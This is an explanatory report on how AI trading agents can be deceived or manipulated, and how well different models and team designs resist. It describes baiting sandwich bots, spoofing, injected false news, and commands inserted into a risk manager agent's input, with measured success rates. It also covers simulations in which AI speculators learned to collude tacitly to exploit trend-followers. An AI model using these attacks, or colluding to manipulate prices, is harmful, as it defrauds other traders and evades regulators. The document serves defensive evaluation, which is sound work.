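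An AI agent with a public wallet could reveal similar patterns. In October 2025, the company Nof1 began a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded crypto derivatives with $10,000 of real money on Hyperliquid, an exchange whose records are public. Anyone could follow the models' positions, and Nof1 published the explanations the models gave for their trades.

From a few weeks of completed trades, a rival could learn how much an agent usually buys, how long it holds a position and which price movements it reacts to. If the agent trades with borrowed money, others can also use its public position to estimate the price at which the exchange would force it to sell. A rival could try to push the price to that level and buy cheaply from the forced sale.

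Moving the price of bitcoin to exploit a $10,000 account would make little sense, because it would cost far more than the account is worth. The tactic might be worthwhile against a larger account, or many similar accounts, holding a token that few people trade. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone exploited the Alpha Arena models this way.

### Bots that fell for bait

Bots that carry out sandwich attacks are predictable too, because they try to buy ahead of any large purchase that looks profitable. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made $25 million from this in about 12 seconds. According to prosecutors, they placed bait orders to buy tokens that hardly anyone traded. The bots bought the tokens first, expecting to sell them at a higher price after the brothers' purchases. The brothers then exploited a bug in MEV-Boost, software that most of Ethereum's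 block producers use, and changed the transactions so that the brothers sold tokens to the bots instead of buying them.

A jury failed to agree on a verdict in 2025, and a federal judge in Manhattan acquitted both men on 16 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that Judge Jessica Clarke found no evidence of the false statements that a wire fraud conviction required. She also noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct".

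The ruling suggests that the owner of an AI agent shouldn't count on American criminal law to punish someone who tricks the agent with real orders instead of false statements. It doesn't make baiting legal in general, and Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed some other crime.

In 2026, another attacker baited jaredfromsubway.eth, one of Ethereum's best-known sandwich bots. According to CoinDesk's *Ethereum's biggest 'sandwich' bot drained of $7.5 million in ironic exploit* (2026), the attacker spent several weeks creating fake tokens and exchanges that resembled real ones. While trading with them, the bot gave the attacker's programs permission to move its funds, which the attacker later used to take more than $7.5 million.

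Both attackers studied how the bot reacted to an opportunity and then created one, so neither needed to break into the bot or steal its private key. A language model might detect a fake token that a simpler bot would miss, but it would be open to the same kind of attack if it approved unfamiliar programs whenever a trade looked profitable.

### False orders and false price patterns

An attacker can also influence an agent through market data, for example by spoofing. In 2011, Michael Coscia, an American high-frequency trader, would place a small order to sell futures and then several large orders to buy at higher prices. He meant to cancel the large orders, but they made demand look strong, so other traders bought from his small one. He then did the reverse to buy the futures back cheaply. Coscia made almost $1.6 million in a few weeks and later received a three-year prison sentence. Britain's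 financial regulator said that his profits on a London exchange came mainly at the expense of other traders using automated systems.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 explicitly banned spoofing in American futures markets, and the EU and Britain treat it as market abuse. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing and manipulation in the markets for precious metals and US government debt.

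Whether spoofing would fool an AI agent depends on the data it receives. If the agent receives only prices and trading volumes, a false order can affect it only by causing other people to trade. If it also receives a list of open orders, it might mistake false demand for real demand. But a language model can take seconds or minutes to reach a decision, and a spoofer often cancels within a fraction of a second, so most false orders would appear and disappear between the agent's readings. Researchers do not appear to have tested this directly.

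Misleading a trading program is easier than profiting from the deception. In *Adversarial trading* (2021), a simulated trader tried to fool a market maker, a program that continually offers to buy and sell. The market maker did worse, but the adversary lost money on average. The ordinary investors in the simulation benefited, as their average loss fell by half. An attacker who moves a price with real trades has to pay for them, and other people may collect the profit.

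Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, tested language models on manipulated price histories. Their crypto trading test used real historical data in four versions:

- The baseline version left the prices unchanged.
- The noisy version added random price movements of about 2% and occasional jumps in trading volume.
- The "meta" version added false breakouts, in which a price appears to leave its usual range and then returns.
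- The adversarial version added false signals aimed at common trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average price rises above a longer-term one.

The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100, based on its profit, its risk-adjusted return, its share of winning trades and its largest loss from a peak. Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 35 on every version, each varying by no more than two points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these models traded very little or bought and held, so the false signals had few decisions to influence.

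The other five models scored higher and probably traded more actively:

| Model | Baseline | Noisy | Meta | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |

Only Gemma3-27B, a small open model from Google, did noticeably worse on manipulated data, and random noise lowered its score far more than signals designed to deceive it. The other four models scored slightly higher with the deceptive signals than on the baseline. This is weak evidence that they could recognise manipulation, because the false signals might have led to profitable trades by chance.

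The test had only six crypto tasks and ran each model once, so luck could explain differences of several points. The price patterns were also fixed in advance, whereas a real manipulator could watch how an agent responded and adjust, as the attackers did with the sandwich bots.

### How AI speculators learned to exploit trend-followers

Price manipulation becomes more profitable when enough traders follow trends, because their purchases extend a rise that someone else started. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji built a model of such a market. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations in which AI speculators learned to exploit trend-followers without being instructed to or communicating with each other.

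The speculators have accurate information about how an asset's value is changing. They learn through Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable it expects each action to be in each situation. After every trade it updates the table. In its standard form the update is:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action and r is the profit it brought. α determines how much the program learns from new experience, and γ determines how much weight it gives future profits. The last term is the program's estimate of the best result from the next situation, s′. The speculators in this study used a more advanced version that could plan ahead.

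When good news raises the asset's true value, the speculators buy more than the news justifies, pushing the price above that value. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too. The speculators sell to them at the inflated price before it falls back to the true value. The same strategy works in reverse after bad news.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why this kind of cooperation should be difficult. Once the price is far too high, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. And if someone abandons the plan before a bubble has formed, the others have little opportunity to punish them. The programs overcame both problems by learning to treat certain price movements as a sign that someone had abandoned the plan, and to change their trading in response.

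This matters for AI agents that follow trends, as Wang and Saxena's test agent did. Checking the news wouldn't have protected such an agent, because each cycle began with a real change in the asset's value. Proving wrongdoing would also be hard. Goldstein points out that regulators investigating collusion usually look for communication or intent, and these programs needed neither.

Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because an AI program, unlike a human volunteer, doesn't know it is in an experiment. That removes one common problem, but the researchers still decided how strongly the trend-followers reacted and how much money other traders had to correct the price. According to Dou, the speculators settled on these destabilising strategies when trend-following was strong. Nobody knows how close trend-following in real markets is to that strength. The speculators were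 also specialised learning programs, so the results don't show that language models would discover the same strategies.

### Can private routes hide an order?

The most common defence against sandwich attacks is to keep the order out of the public queue. On Ethereum, a trader can send it directly to the companies that build blocks. Some services also run an order-flow auction, in which they show details of the order to other traders, who bid for the right to trade immediately after it. The customer receives part of the winning bid. Other blockchains have their own ways of protecting orders, and each requires the agent to trust somebody:

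| Blockchain | How it handles pending orders | Whom the trader must trust | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, private routes | Sends them to block builders, sometimes through an auction | Builders, the auction operator and bidders | 30,607 |
| Solana | Sends them to the next few block producers | Those producers | 28.0 million |
| Monad | Sends them to the next few block producers | Those producers | 0 |
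| Base | One operator receives and orders them | The operator | 1,889 |
| Arbitrum | One operator receives and orders them | The operator | 0 |
| Tron | Shows them publicly but processes them in order of arrival | Block producers, to respect that order | 38,567 |

The attack counts from Heimbach and colleagues are a poor way to rank blockchains by safety. Monad had been open for only seven months when the study ended, and Solana had no sustained attacks until late 2023, more than three years after its launch. Some blockchains may have few attacks because nobody has looked for a weakness yet.

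On Ethereum, 63% of the victims' orders appeared in data from at least one of four auction services. From August 2025 onwards, most of these were in data from Blink, which shows complete orders to approved traders. Many of the orders had passed through several services, so Heimbach and colleagues don't conclude that the attacker got them from Blink. They found signs that a single operator controlled all seven attacking bots.

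Sending an order through several private services can make it less private than sending it through one. Each service may hide different details, so someone who receives two versions can learn more than either service meant to reveal. An agent's software may use several services to get an order through quickly, and the customer might never know. Orders can also leak by accident, because Ethereum occasionally discards a block after its contents have become public. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,875 private trades that were probably exposed this way and that attackers then sandwiched in a later block.

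A setting meant to prevent front-running may cover only some of the routes by which attackers can place trades. On Solana, the trading application with the most sandwich-attack victims was Axiom. It had switched on such a setting for 98.5% of its users' trades that attackers sandwiched after the setting became available. The setting applies to only one route, and most of the attacks showed no sign of having used that route.

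Tron says that processing orders as they arrive stops about 98% of front-running. Heimbach and colleagues dispute this because the bots they identified profited from 74–96% of their attacks. However, their count would leave out attempts where the attacker lost the race to trade first, since those don't produce a sandwich attack. Tron's figure could therefore be right even though thousands of attacks succeeded.

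Many traders seem to think private routes are worth using. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) found that 37% of Ethereum users first used a private route within 60 days of their first sandwich attack. Some would have switched anyway, because private transactions rose from about 32% to 50% of all transactions between November 2024 and February 2025. Mancino and Rezzoli also counted 2,932 attacks on private trades in the last two months of 2024, with a median loss of about $27. That count is probably too high, because Heimbach and colleagues found far fewer attacks and attribute part of the difference to gaps in the data that made some public trades look private.

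### Auctions, smaller orders and price limits

A batch auction collects orders for a short time and charges every buyer of the same asset the same price, so an attacker gains nothing from being first within the batch. In the earlier example, suppose the attacker's 50,000 USDC and the agent's 100,000 USDC enter one batch, which then trades with the exchange as a single order. Both pay 2,150 USDC per ETH, and the agent receives 46.51 ETH instead of 45.38. The attacker could still gain about 2,440 USDC by selling in the next batch, provided nobody else sold first.

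The main drawback is having to wait for the batch to close, which matters most to an agent trying to act on news before other traders. The agent must also trust whoever collects the orders to keep them secret and calculate the price fairly. CoW Protocol, a well-known service of this kind, has outside firms compete to offer the best prices. This reduces the need to trust any one firm, although the firms can see the orders.

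Splitting a large order into smaller ones requires trust only in the agent's own software. The agent would still receive a total of 47.62 ETH from ten purchases of 10,000 USDC if nobody else traded in between. If other traders brought the price back to 2,000 USDC per ETH after each purchase, it would receive 49.75 ETH.

Smaller orders are also less attractive to attack. With a 1% slippage limit, an attacker could gain about 100 USDC from each small order, compared with 1,050 from the single large one, but would need to trade roughly the same amount each time. An exchange fee of 0.3% would take about 60 USDC per attack, which is more than half the gain from a small order but only about 6% of the gain from the large one.

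However, an agent that splits its order into ten purchases pays ten transaction fees, and the price may rise before it finishes buying. A regular schedule can also reveal the plan, as it apparently did for the three wallets on Base. Random times and amounts make the next purchase harder to predict, though a rival who notices the first few can still guess that more will follow. Ordinary software should choose the random numbers, because a language model may repeat the same choices.

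Slippage limits are the simplest remedy and require little trust, since the exchange's own program enforces them. They block some trades the agent would have wanted, because prices can move by more than the limit for ordinary reasons. On Ethereum, the agent may also have to pay a fee for the failed transaction.

The limit protects the agent only from price changes after it receives a quote. Someone who predicts the order, or causes it with a false report, can buy before the agent asks for a price. In the example, the agent would then receive a quote of 45.38 ETH, and its purchase would pass a 1% limit. Comparing the quote with prices on other exchanges could reveal the earlier purchase if the attacker had traded on only one exchange. If the price had risen everywhere, the agent would have to work out whether the cause was manipulation or other people reacting to the same news.

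## Are stronger models or teams of agents harder to deceive?

Stronger models reject some false information that fools weaker ones, but researchers have not yet found a model that reliably ignores invented events. Some teams of agents do better than a single agent, and the size of the improvement depends on how the team decides and whether its members read different sources.

### What a better model can notice

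Wang and Saxena repeated their test with two stronger OpenAI models, using five of their false items and five stocks. GPT-4o is the full-size version of GPT-4o-mini, the model in their test agent, and GPT-5 is a later model that reasons before it answers. The table gives the share of decisions that changed.

| False content | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented events (two items) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
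| A vague claim about investors' mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Made-up technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| All five items | 65% | 44% | 45% |

GPT-4o could reject the made-up indicators because it already had the real ones. If a share price has risen above its 50-day average according to a post, but is below it in the agent's own data, the model can detect the contradiction. Wang and Saxena think the invented agreement between sources failed because it also conflicted with the real indicators.

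A model can judge whether a report of a chief executive's overnight arrest is plausible, but it cannot determine from market data or by reasoning whether the arrest happened. It needs information from outside the conversation.

GPT-5's results are more mixed. It acted on the made-up indicators more often than either older model, but this test used one item on five stocks, so each stock accounts for 20 percentage points. It ignored the arrest report on Apple and Microsoft, in which it held no position. On the other three stocks, which Wang and Saxena say it already owned, the same report reversed its decision in 33% to 100% of runs.

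Liu and colleagues found some evidence that models can use data to catch contradictions. False news changed 16 of their bitcoin agent's 60 decisions, but only 11 when they gave the agent structured evidence from past prices. Many of the false items altered a figure or reversed a price movement, so price data could contradict them. A difference of five decisions is too small to establish how large the benefit is.

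### A label that gave the attack away

Wang and Saxena tested GPT-4o-mini and three other models with and without the label that marked false items as adversarial. They used 12 of their strongest items and presented the unlabelled ones as ordinary headlines at the top of the news instead of at the end.

| Model | Labelled | Ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
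| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude appeared immune when the item was marked as an attack, but not after the researchers removed that label. It was right to ignore the marked item, but that is little evidence of whether it can recognise a false report. The researchers changed the label and the position together, so the test can't separate their effects.

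They had also picked the items that worked best on GPT-4o-mini. Items chosen to fool Claude might do better than 46%, while randomly chosen ones would probably do worse.

### Newer models and old hoaxes

In their companion study, Wang and Saxena tested three newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares and read an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two in every case, almost always selling all 300 shares.

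This helps fill a gap in the main experiment, where the agent planned to sell any shares it owned even without false news. Luna never traded when there was no headline, so the headline clearly caused its sales. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes sold after a price fall alone, which makes their 100% slightly harder to interpret. A report of an SEC investigation had changed only 29% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions when it owned nothing, so owning the shares may matter more than which model decides.

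The researchers replayed three other real hoaxes besides the forged Emulex press release, which made all three models sell. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold on the hacked Associated Press tweet and on a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about those two hoaxes, and its stated reason was usually that the report needed confirmation. It also ignored a 2022 tweet from an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly, on which Gemini sold in 97% of cases and DeepSeek in 25%.

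A careful investor would want Luna's caution, but it was inconsistent. Luna asked for confirmation of an explosion at the White House, yet usually sold in response to an SEC investigation that no named source had reported.

Famous hoaxes make poor tests because a model may remember them, which wouldn't help it with a new hoax. Gemini apparently remembered the 2013 Associated Press hack. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and often identified the hack. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold 96% of the time.

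### Suspicion without a way to check

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested newer models on forecasts of stock returns. They placed one invented article at the top of five news passages. Of the forecasts that had originally contradicted the article, the proportion that switched to match it was 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, 83% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 87% for GPT-5.6 and 97% for Grok 4.20. Rerunning the forecasts without the invented article reversed about 17%.

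The researchers then showed four of these models each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. If 100 of every 10,000 articles were fabricated, the models would flag 98 of those and about 4,550 genuine articles, so only about 2% of their warnings would be correct.

When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was invented, the models identified it 94% of the time. They may have recognised the style, because an AI model had written the invented articles. When the researchers instead took genuine articles and changed one fact in each, the models flagged only 35% of them. But these altered articles were less persuasive. They reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, compared with 74% for wholly invented articles in the same test.

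The models also rarely raised doubts unless asked. In ordinary forecasts, 95% of their explanations relied on the invented event and only 6% questioned it.

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are among the strongest publicly available models. They also didn't test GPT-6 Sol, now the default model in TradingAgents, a popular open-source team of trading agents. These models may ask for confirmation more often than their predecessors, as Luna sometimes did, and may be better at searching for it, but they still can't confirm an event as recent as last night's arrest without looking it up.

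### How a team reaches its decision

Developers often divide the work among several agents, usually by giving the same model different instructions. There are four common designs:

- In a pipeline, each agent passes its report to the next. A news analyst might report to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader.
- In a star, several analysts report separately to one agent, which combines their views for the trader.
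- In a debate, the analysts read and answer each other's arguments before the trader decides.
- In a vote, each analyst recommends buying, selling or holding, and software follows the majority.

Wang and Saxena tested the first three on eight stocks, with one false item of each kind. They counted any change between buying, selling and holding.

| Design | All false content | Invented event |
|---|---|---|
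| Single agent | 75% | 100% |
| Pipeline | 28% | 12% |
| Star | 9% | 12% |
| Debate | 74% | 100% |

These figures use the single agent's normal decision as the baseline. Measured against each team's own normal decision, the rates were 31% for the pipeline, 10% for the star and 84% for the debate.

The false claim appeared in at least one analyst's report in every run. In the star team, the combining agent compared it with the other analysts' views and the real indicators, then gave the trader a cautious summary, and the trader usually did nothing. In the debate team, the analysts repeated the claim to each other until the trader saw three of them agreeing, although all three had read the same item.

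The star's caution would probably also delay its response to genuine news. If a genuine report of an arrest used the same words as a false one, the team would have no reason to treat it differently, so it would usually ignore the report until more evidence appeared. On ordinary news, the star traded as often as the single agent, but both traded only one of the eight stocks. The experiment didn't include genuine news as dramatic as the false reports.

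In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) compared debate among three agents with a majority vote among three agents that did not communicate, using questions about common sense, facts and morals. When one agent in each group had read the same false passage, debate was no better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. When two or three agents had read the passage, debate was often more accurate than the vote, by up to 24 points.

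The models already had some information relevant to many of those questions, so discussion could bring out the right answer. Debate may not have helped the trading agents because none of them had information about whether an arrest took place.

Becker and colleagues also tried adding one sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable. The warning recovered up to 18 points of accuracy in debates that ended in a vote, with no significant loss when the passage was true. It would be easy to try on trading agents, but it might not work as well. Lu and Zhang's sceptical forecaster had instructions to distrust speculative reports, yet false articles moved it further than they moved the plain version.

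### When analysts read different sources

A team is more likely to resist deception if the false information reaches only some of its members. In Sua and colleagues' experiment on Apple shares, only one of the team's three analysts read social media, while the single agent read everything. The table shows how much false, negative posts changed the month's return as their share of the posts rose from 15% to 75%. Each range gives the best and worst results, in percentage points.

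| Design | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 to −6.2 | −4.5 to −5.2 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 to −4.4 | −1.5 to −6.1 |
| Two coordinators who share their views | −0.3 to −2.4 | −1.5 to −2.1 |
| One coordinator looks for reasons to buy, another for reasons to sell | −0.1 to −1.3 | +0.4 to −0.9 |
| Three coordinators, each comparing two kinds of source | +0.1 to −1.1 | +0.2 to −0.8 |

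In the last two designs, another agent combined the coordinators' conclusions. Both designs prevented most of the loss with either model. The simplest team was less dependable. With Qwen2.5, it lost more than the single agent once false posts made up 60% of what its social media analyst read.

Even random posts changed the return by up to 2.4 points, so the differences between the best designs are too small to rank them. The single agent's larger loss is more convincing, but it comes from one stock in one month.

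Teams that search for their own news are also more likely to find the false article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from published descriptions: the AIA Forecaster, in which ten agents search separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts, and an xAI system that averages eight forecasts. The rebuilt systems found the false article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a forecaster that searched once.

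When the researchers placed the article directly in the search results, it reversed 80% of a single forecaster's opposing forecasts, compared with 54% for the AIA team design and 60% for xAI's. But with Grok 4.20 as the model, the rates were 97% for the single forecaster, 96% for the AIA design and 93% for xAI's, so the teams provided almost no protection.

The AIA supervisor noticed in 29% of runs that the story had weak support, but it could replace the team's forecast only when it was highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. The companies' own versions may have safeguards that their published descriptions leave out.

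### Why one false vote can be enough

Na and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of team designs. They tested the designs on Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and bitcoin over 61 trading days from January to March 2026, which gave up to 305 decisions for each combination of design and attack. In the false-news attack, they replaced 10% of the articles that the news analyst read.

They counted an attack as successful only if it produced the decision the attacker wanted:

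ASR = (days changed to the attacker's choice) / (days on which the team would otherwise have chosen something else)

The table gives this rate for false news. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model, and Qwen3 is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Design | GPT-4.1, sell | GPT-4.1, buy | Qwen3, sell | Qwen3, buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading each other's | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
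| Pipeline | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One central decision-maker | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

With GPT-4.1, voting almost completely blocked attempts to make the team sell but was the weakest design against attempts to make it buy. A simple example shows how this can happen:

| Analyst | Normal day | False bad news | False good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market data | Hold | Hold | Hold |
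| Social media | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| News | Hold | Sell | Buy |
| Majority | Hold | None for selling | Buy |

The attacker controls only the news analyst in both cases. False bad news leaves that analyst alone in wanting to sell, but false good news creates a majority because the social media analyst already wanted to buy. On 44.6% of the days that counted towards the buying rate, at least one analyst outside the attacker's control was already voting to buy, which is almost exactly how often the attack worked. When the attacker influenced both the news and social media analysts, the rate rose to 68.7%.

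Voting also resisted selling partly because it rarely led to any trade, with the GPT-4.1 team choosing to hold 96% of the time on normal days. Qwen3 bought so readily by itself that its buying figures rest on only 45 to 106 days and are less precise. Even so, a design that works with one model may fail with another, since letting analysts revise their reports was the best defence against false good news with GPT-4.1 and the worst with Qwen3.

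On average, teams were still harder to manipulate than single agents. The attacks used false news, hidden instructions or an altered objective for one analyst to try to cause a purchase. With GPT-4.1, they succeeded 70.2% of the time against a single agent and 29.1% to 48.1% of the time against the teams. With Qwen3, they succeeded 87.9% of the time against a single agent and 60.1% to 82.2% of the time against the teams.

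Na and colleagues also tested a larger team of GPT-4.1 agents, with analysts, debating researchers, a trader and a risk manager that made the final decision. False news led the team to sell as intended 21.8% of the time and to buy as intended 19.1% of the time. Replacing 80% of the news instead of 10% raised the purchase rate only to 30.6%.

But commands inserted into the risk manager's input worked more than 95% of the time in either direction. This attack requires access to the system, so someone who can only publish news could not carry it out. It still shows the danger of relying on one agent both to check the others' work and to make the final decision. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* describes a test of the same four roles on six technology stocks and also reports weaknesses in every role.

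### Changed decisions and lost money

Na and colleagues measured what happened to a $100,000 portfolio when an attack changed a single day's decision. The attack on the risk manager changed 97% of decisions but reduced the portfolio's value by only $43 per attempt on average. A dishonest researcher changed 48% of decisions and reduced the value by $60. False news changed about 20% and increased it by $4. Many changed decisions had no financial effect, because an order to buy does nothing if the portfolio is already fully invested.

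A campaign lasting the whole three months did more damage. Without an attack, the voting team beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 percentage points. False good news reduced that lead to 0.3 points. The other designs lost between 3.2 and 5.0 points.

The voting team had probably done well because it rarely bought while prices were falling. Once false news led it to buy, it earned roughly the same return as anyone holding those assets. In a rising market, the same attack might have increased its profit.

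For false news, the designs whose decisions changed most often also lost the most in this longer test. This pattern did not hold when the attackers hid instructions in social media posts: the central decision-maker changed 33% of its decisions and lost 1.5 points, while the team that revised its reports changed 28% and lost 6.5 points. The simulation ignored trading costs, which would make frequent unnecessary trades more expensive.

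### Why the studies seem to disagree

Wang and Saxena's star and Na and colleagues' central decision-maker are similar designs, but attacks succeeded 9% of the time against the first and 23.6% against the second. The 23.6% covers only attempts to cause a purchase. Attempts to cause a sale succeeded 5.6% of the time, which is much closer to the star's result. Averaging the two rates would hide how much more often attacks caused a purchase, which matters most to someone whose agent is waiting to buy.

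The studies also exposed their teams to different amounts of false information:

| Study | Who received it | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | The whole team, through a shared news feed | Any change of action |
| Na and colleagues, team designs | One of three analysts | A change to the attacker's choice |
| Sua and colleagues | One of three analysts | A change in return |
| Zhang and Stadie, forced test | Every agent, in its first search | A forecast that switched to the article's side |

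Teams usually did better when only one analyst had read the false information, or when a coordinator compared it with other evidence before anyone traded. They did worse when the agents repeated a shared source to each other. The choice of model could matter more than the team's design, as it did with Grok 4.20.

### What a buyer can conclude

A newer model or a larger team of agents isn't proof that a trading system resists false news. A useful test would use the exact model and design being considered, with false reports that look like ordinary headlines, including good news when the agent has cash and bad news when it owns shares. It would also measure how often the system ignores genuine reports, because otherwise a system that never trades would pass.

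The buyer should also check that the system includes the agents it advertises. When Wang and Saxena examined the published code of QuantAgent, an academic trading system, they couldn't find the risk agent that its paper describes. Speed also matters if the agent will trade on breaking news, since TradingAgents took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration.

A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster is not being deceived. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, forecasters predicted the direction of returns correctly 48% of the time without invented articles and 52% of the time with them. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. These effects nearly cancelled out, so an owner who looked only at average accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

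## Can an agent check where a report came from before it must trade?

An agent can check some things in about a second, such as whether a company has reported an event to its regulator. But an official record of a true story may not appear for days, and false stories can come from genuine accounts. Whether the agent should wait for better evidence depends on how fast the price is moving and how much a mistake would cost.

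### Why the text is not enough

Suppose someone falsely posts on Monday that police have arrested a company's chief executive. On Tuesday, someone posts the same sentence about another company, and it is true. A filter that reads only the sentence must treat both posts the same way, so it can't catch more false reports of this kind without also flagging more true ones. Wang and Saxena write such a filter as D(x), which equals 1 if it flags the text x and 0 if it doesn't.

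This argument applies only to filters that examine one item at a time, use only its text, and run before anyone has verified it. It does not cover filters that also use market data, filings or other news outlets.

Experiments with altered news support the argument. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 slightly alter paragraphs of financial news, for example by changing a figure or reversing the direction of a price movement. They asked 14 language models whether single paragraphs were true or false. The best model was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, and giving the models examples raised the best result only to 56.7%.

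With the original beside the altered version, the models' accuracy rose to between 85% and 97%. But this task was easier, because the original was already identified and the models only had to name the type of change.

Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, seem to contradict this. Their models scored between 49% and 56% on the same kind of paragraphs before further training, and their winning contest entry scored about 96% after it. But the remaining mistakes were concentrated in stories where neither the true nor the altered version had been in the training data. One pair differed only in whether Hilton's shares had risen 11.2% or 0.6%, and nothing in the wording shows which is right.

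Hoang and Nguyen don't think their models simply memorised the answers, but the models may have benefited from seeing the other half of a pair or learned to recognise GPT-4.1's style. Neither would help much with a new false report written by a person.

### Which company, and what happened?

Before an agent can check a report, it has to work out exactly which company the report is about, what supposedly happened, and when. In the United States, the SEC gives each company that files with it a ten-digit number. The SEC's *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* describes a free service that uses this number to return the company's current and former names, ticker symbols and recent filings. The lookup takes about a second and prevents confusion between companies with similar names, but it can't confirm that the event happened.

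The agent can sometimes check a detail against data it already has. For example, if new trades in a share keep appearing despite a reported trading halt, that part of the report is probably false. An attacker could leave such details out, but in Wang and Saxena's wording test, the false arrest report stopped working without them. Specific events are also easier to verify than vague claims about investors' mood.

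The date matters too. An old story can be accurate and name the right company, yet give no reason to trade today.

### Looking for the company's own announcement

American public companies report sudden, important events on Form 8-K, which anyone can read in the SEC's EDGAR database. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* lists events that require one, including a bankruptcy, a change of auditor, and the departure of a chief executive or chief financial officer. Companies usually have four business days to file.

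EDGAR distributes filings as soon as it accepts them, according to the SEC, and the public lookup service usually updates in less than a second, though it can take longer at busy times. The delay comes from the company. If its finance chief resigns on Monday, it can file on Friday and still meet the deadline. *Business Beats Basics Chapter 19 8K* (2024) points out that some companies miss the deadline.

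This makes a missing filing weak evidence against a report at first and much stronger later. Suppose an agent thinks a resignation story is 50% likely to be true, and that 20% of companies would file within an hour of a real resignation. If it finds no filing after an hour, the probability falls only to 44%. If 95% would file by the deadline and the agent still finds nothing by then, it falls to about 5%.

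Some events may never produce an 8-K. The SEC's guide, which doesn't cover every requirement, has no category for an executive's arrest or the start of an SEC investigation, although companies can voluntarily report anything they consider important. Companies must generally release important information to everyone at the same time, but they can do so without an 8-K, so an agent should also check the company's own news page. For shares listed in other countries, it would need the local exchange's announcements.

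A matching filing is good evidence that the company made the announcement, but it doesn't prove the announcement is true, because EDGAR can accept a filing without anyone at the SEC confirming its contents. The SEC's *Accessing EDGAR Data* explains that filings can be corrected or removed later, and that if a filing is removed on a later day, older daily indexes still list it. An agent should therefore check the live record instead of a saved list.

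EDGAR also provides figures from companies' financial statements, usually within a minute of filing. An agent can use them to check a claim about last year's profit, but not an allegation that the company made those figures up. The false 2018 article about Farmland Partners made that kind of allegation.

### What a signature proves

An agent can check in a fraction of a second whether a page came from a company's real web address or from a similar-looking one. A digital signature is stronger evidence. The publisher uses a private key to create a code for a particular file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

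Content Credentials is an open standard, used mainly for images and video, for attaching a signed record of how a file was made and edited. Most news reaches trading agents as plain text with no such record, and websites often remove the record when they copy a file. An agent can therefore learn little from a missing record about whether a story is true.

If Emulex had signed its announcements, a signature check would have exposed Mark Jakob's forged press release, because he didn't have the company's key. The same check would have exposed the false post from the SEC's X account only if the SEC had kept its signing key separate from the account. Wang and Saxena conclude that all four hoaxes they replayed would probably have passed a weaker check that looked only at the source's name.

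A valid signature can also make a false claim more convincing. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested an AI agent that had to choose between two software packages. The description of one package contained a false statement about the other, for example that its developers had stopped working on it. The agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 cases. When the researchers added a valid signature, which proved only who had published the package, the agent still chose that package in 69 cases. In half of its replies, it gave the signature as a reason to believe the claim about the competitor.

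Telling the agent who had made each statement didn't help either, since the attack again succeeded in all 72 cases. The attack's success rate varied widely across other models and was zero for some.

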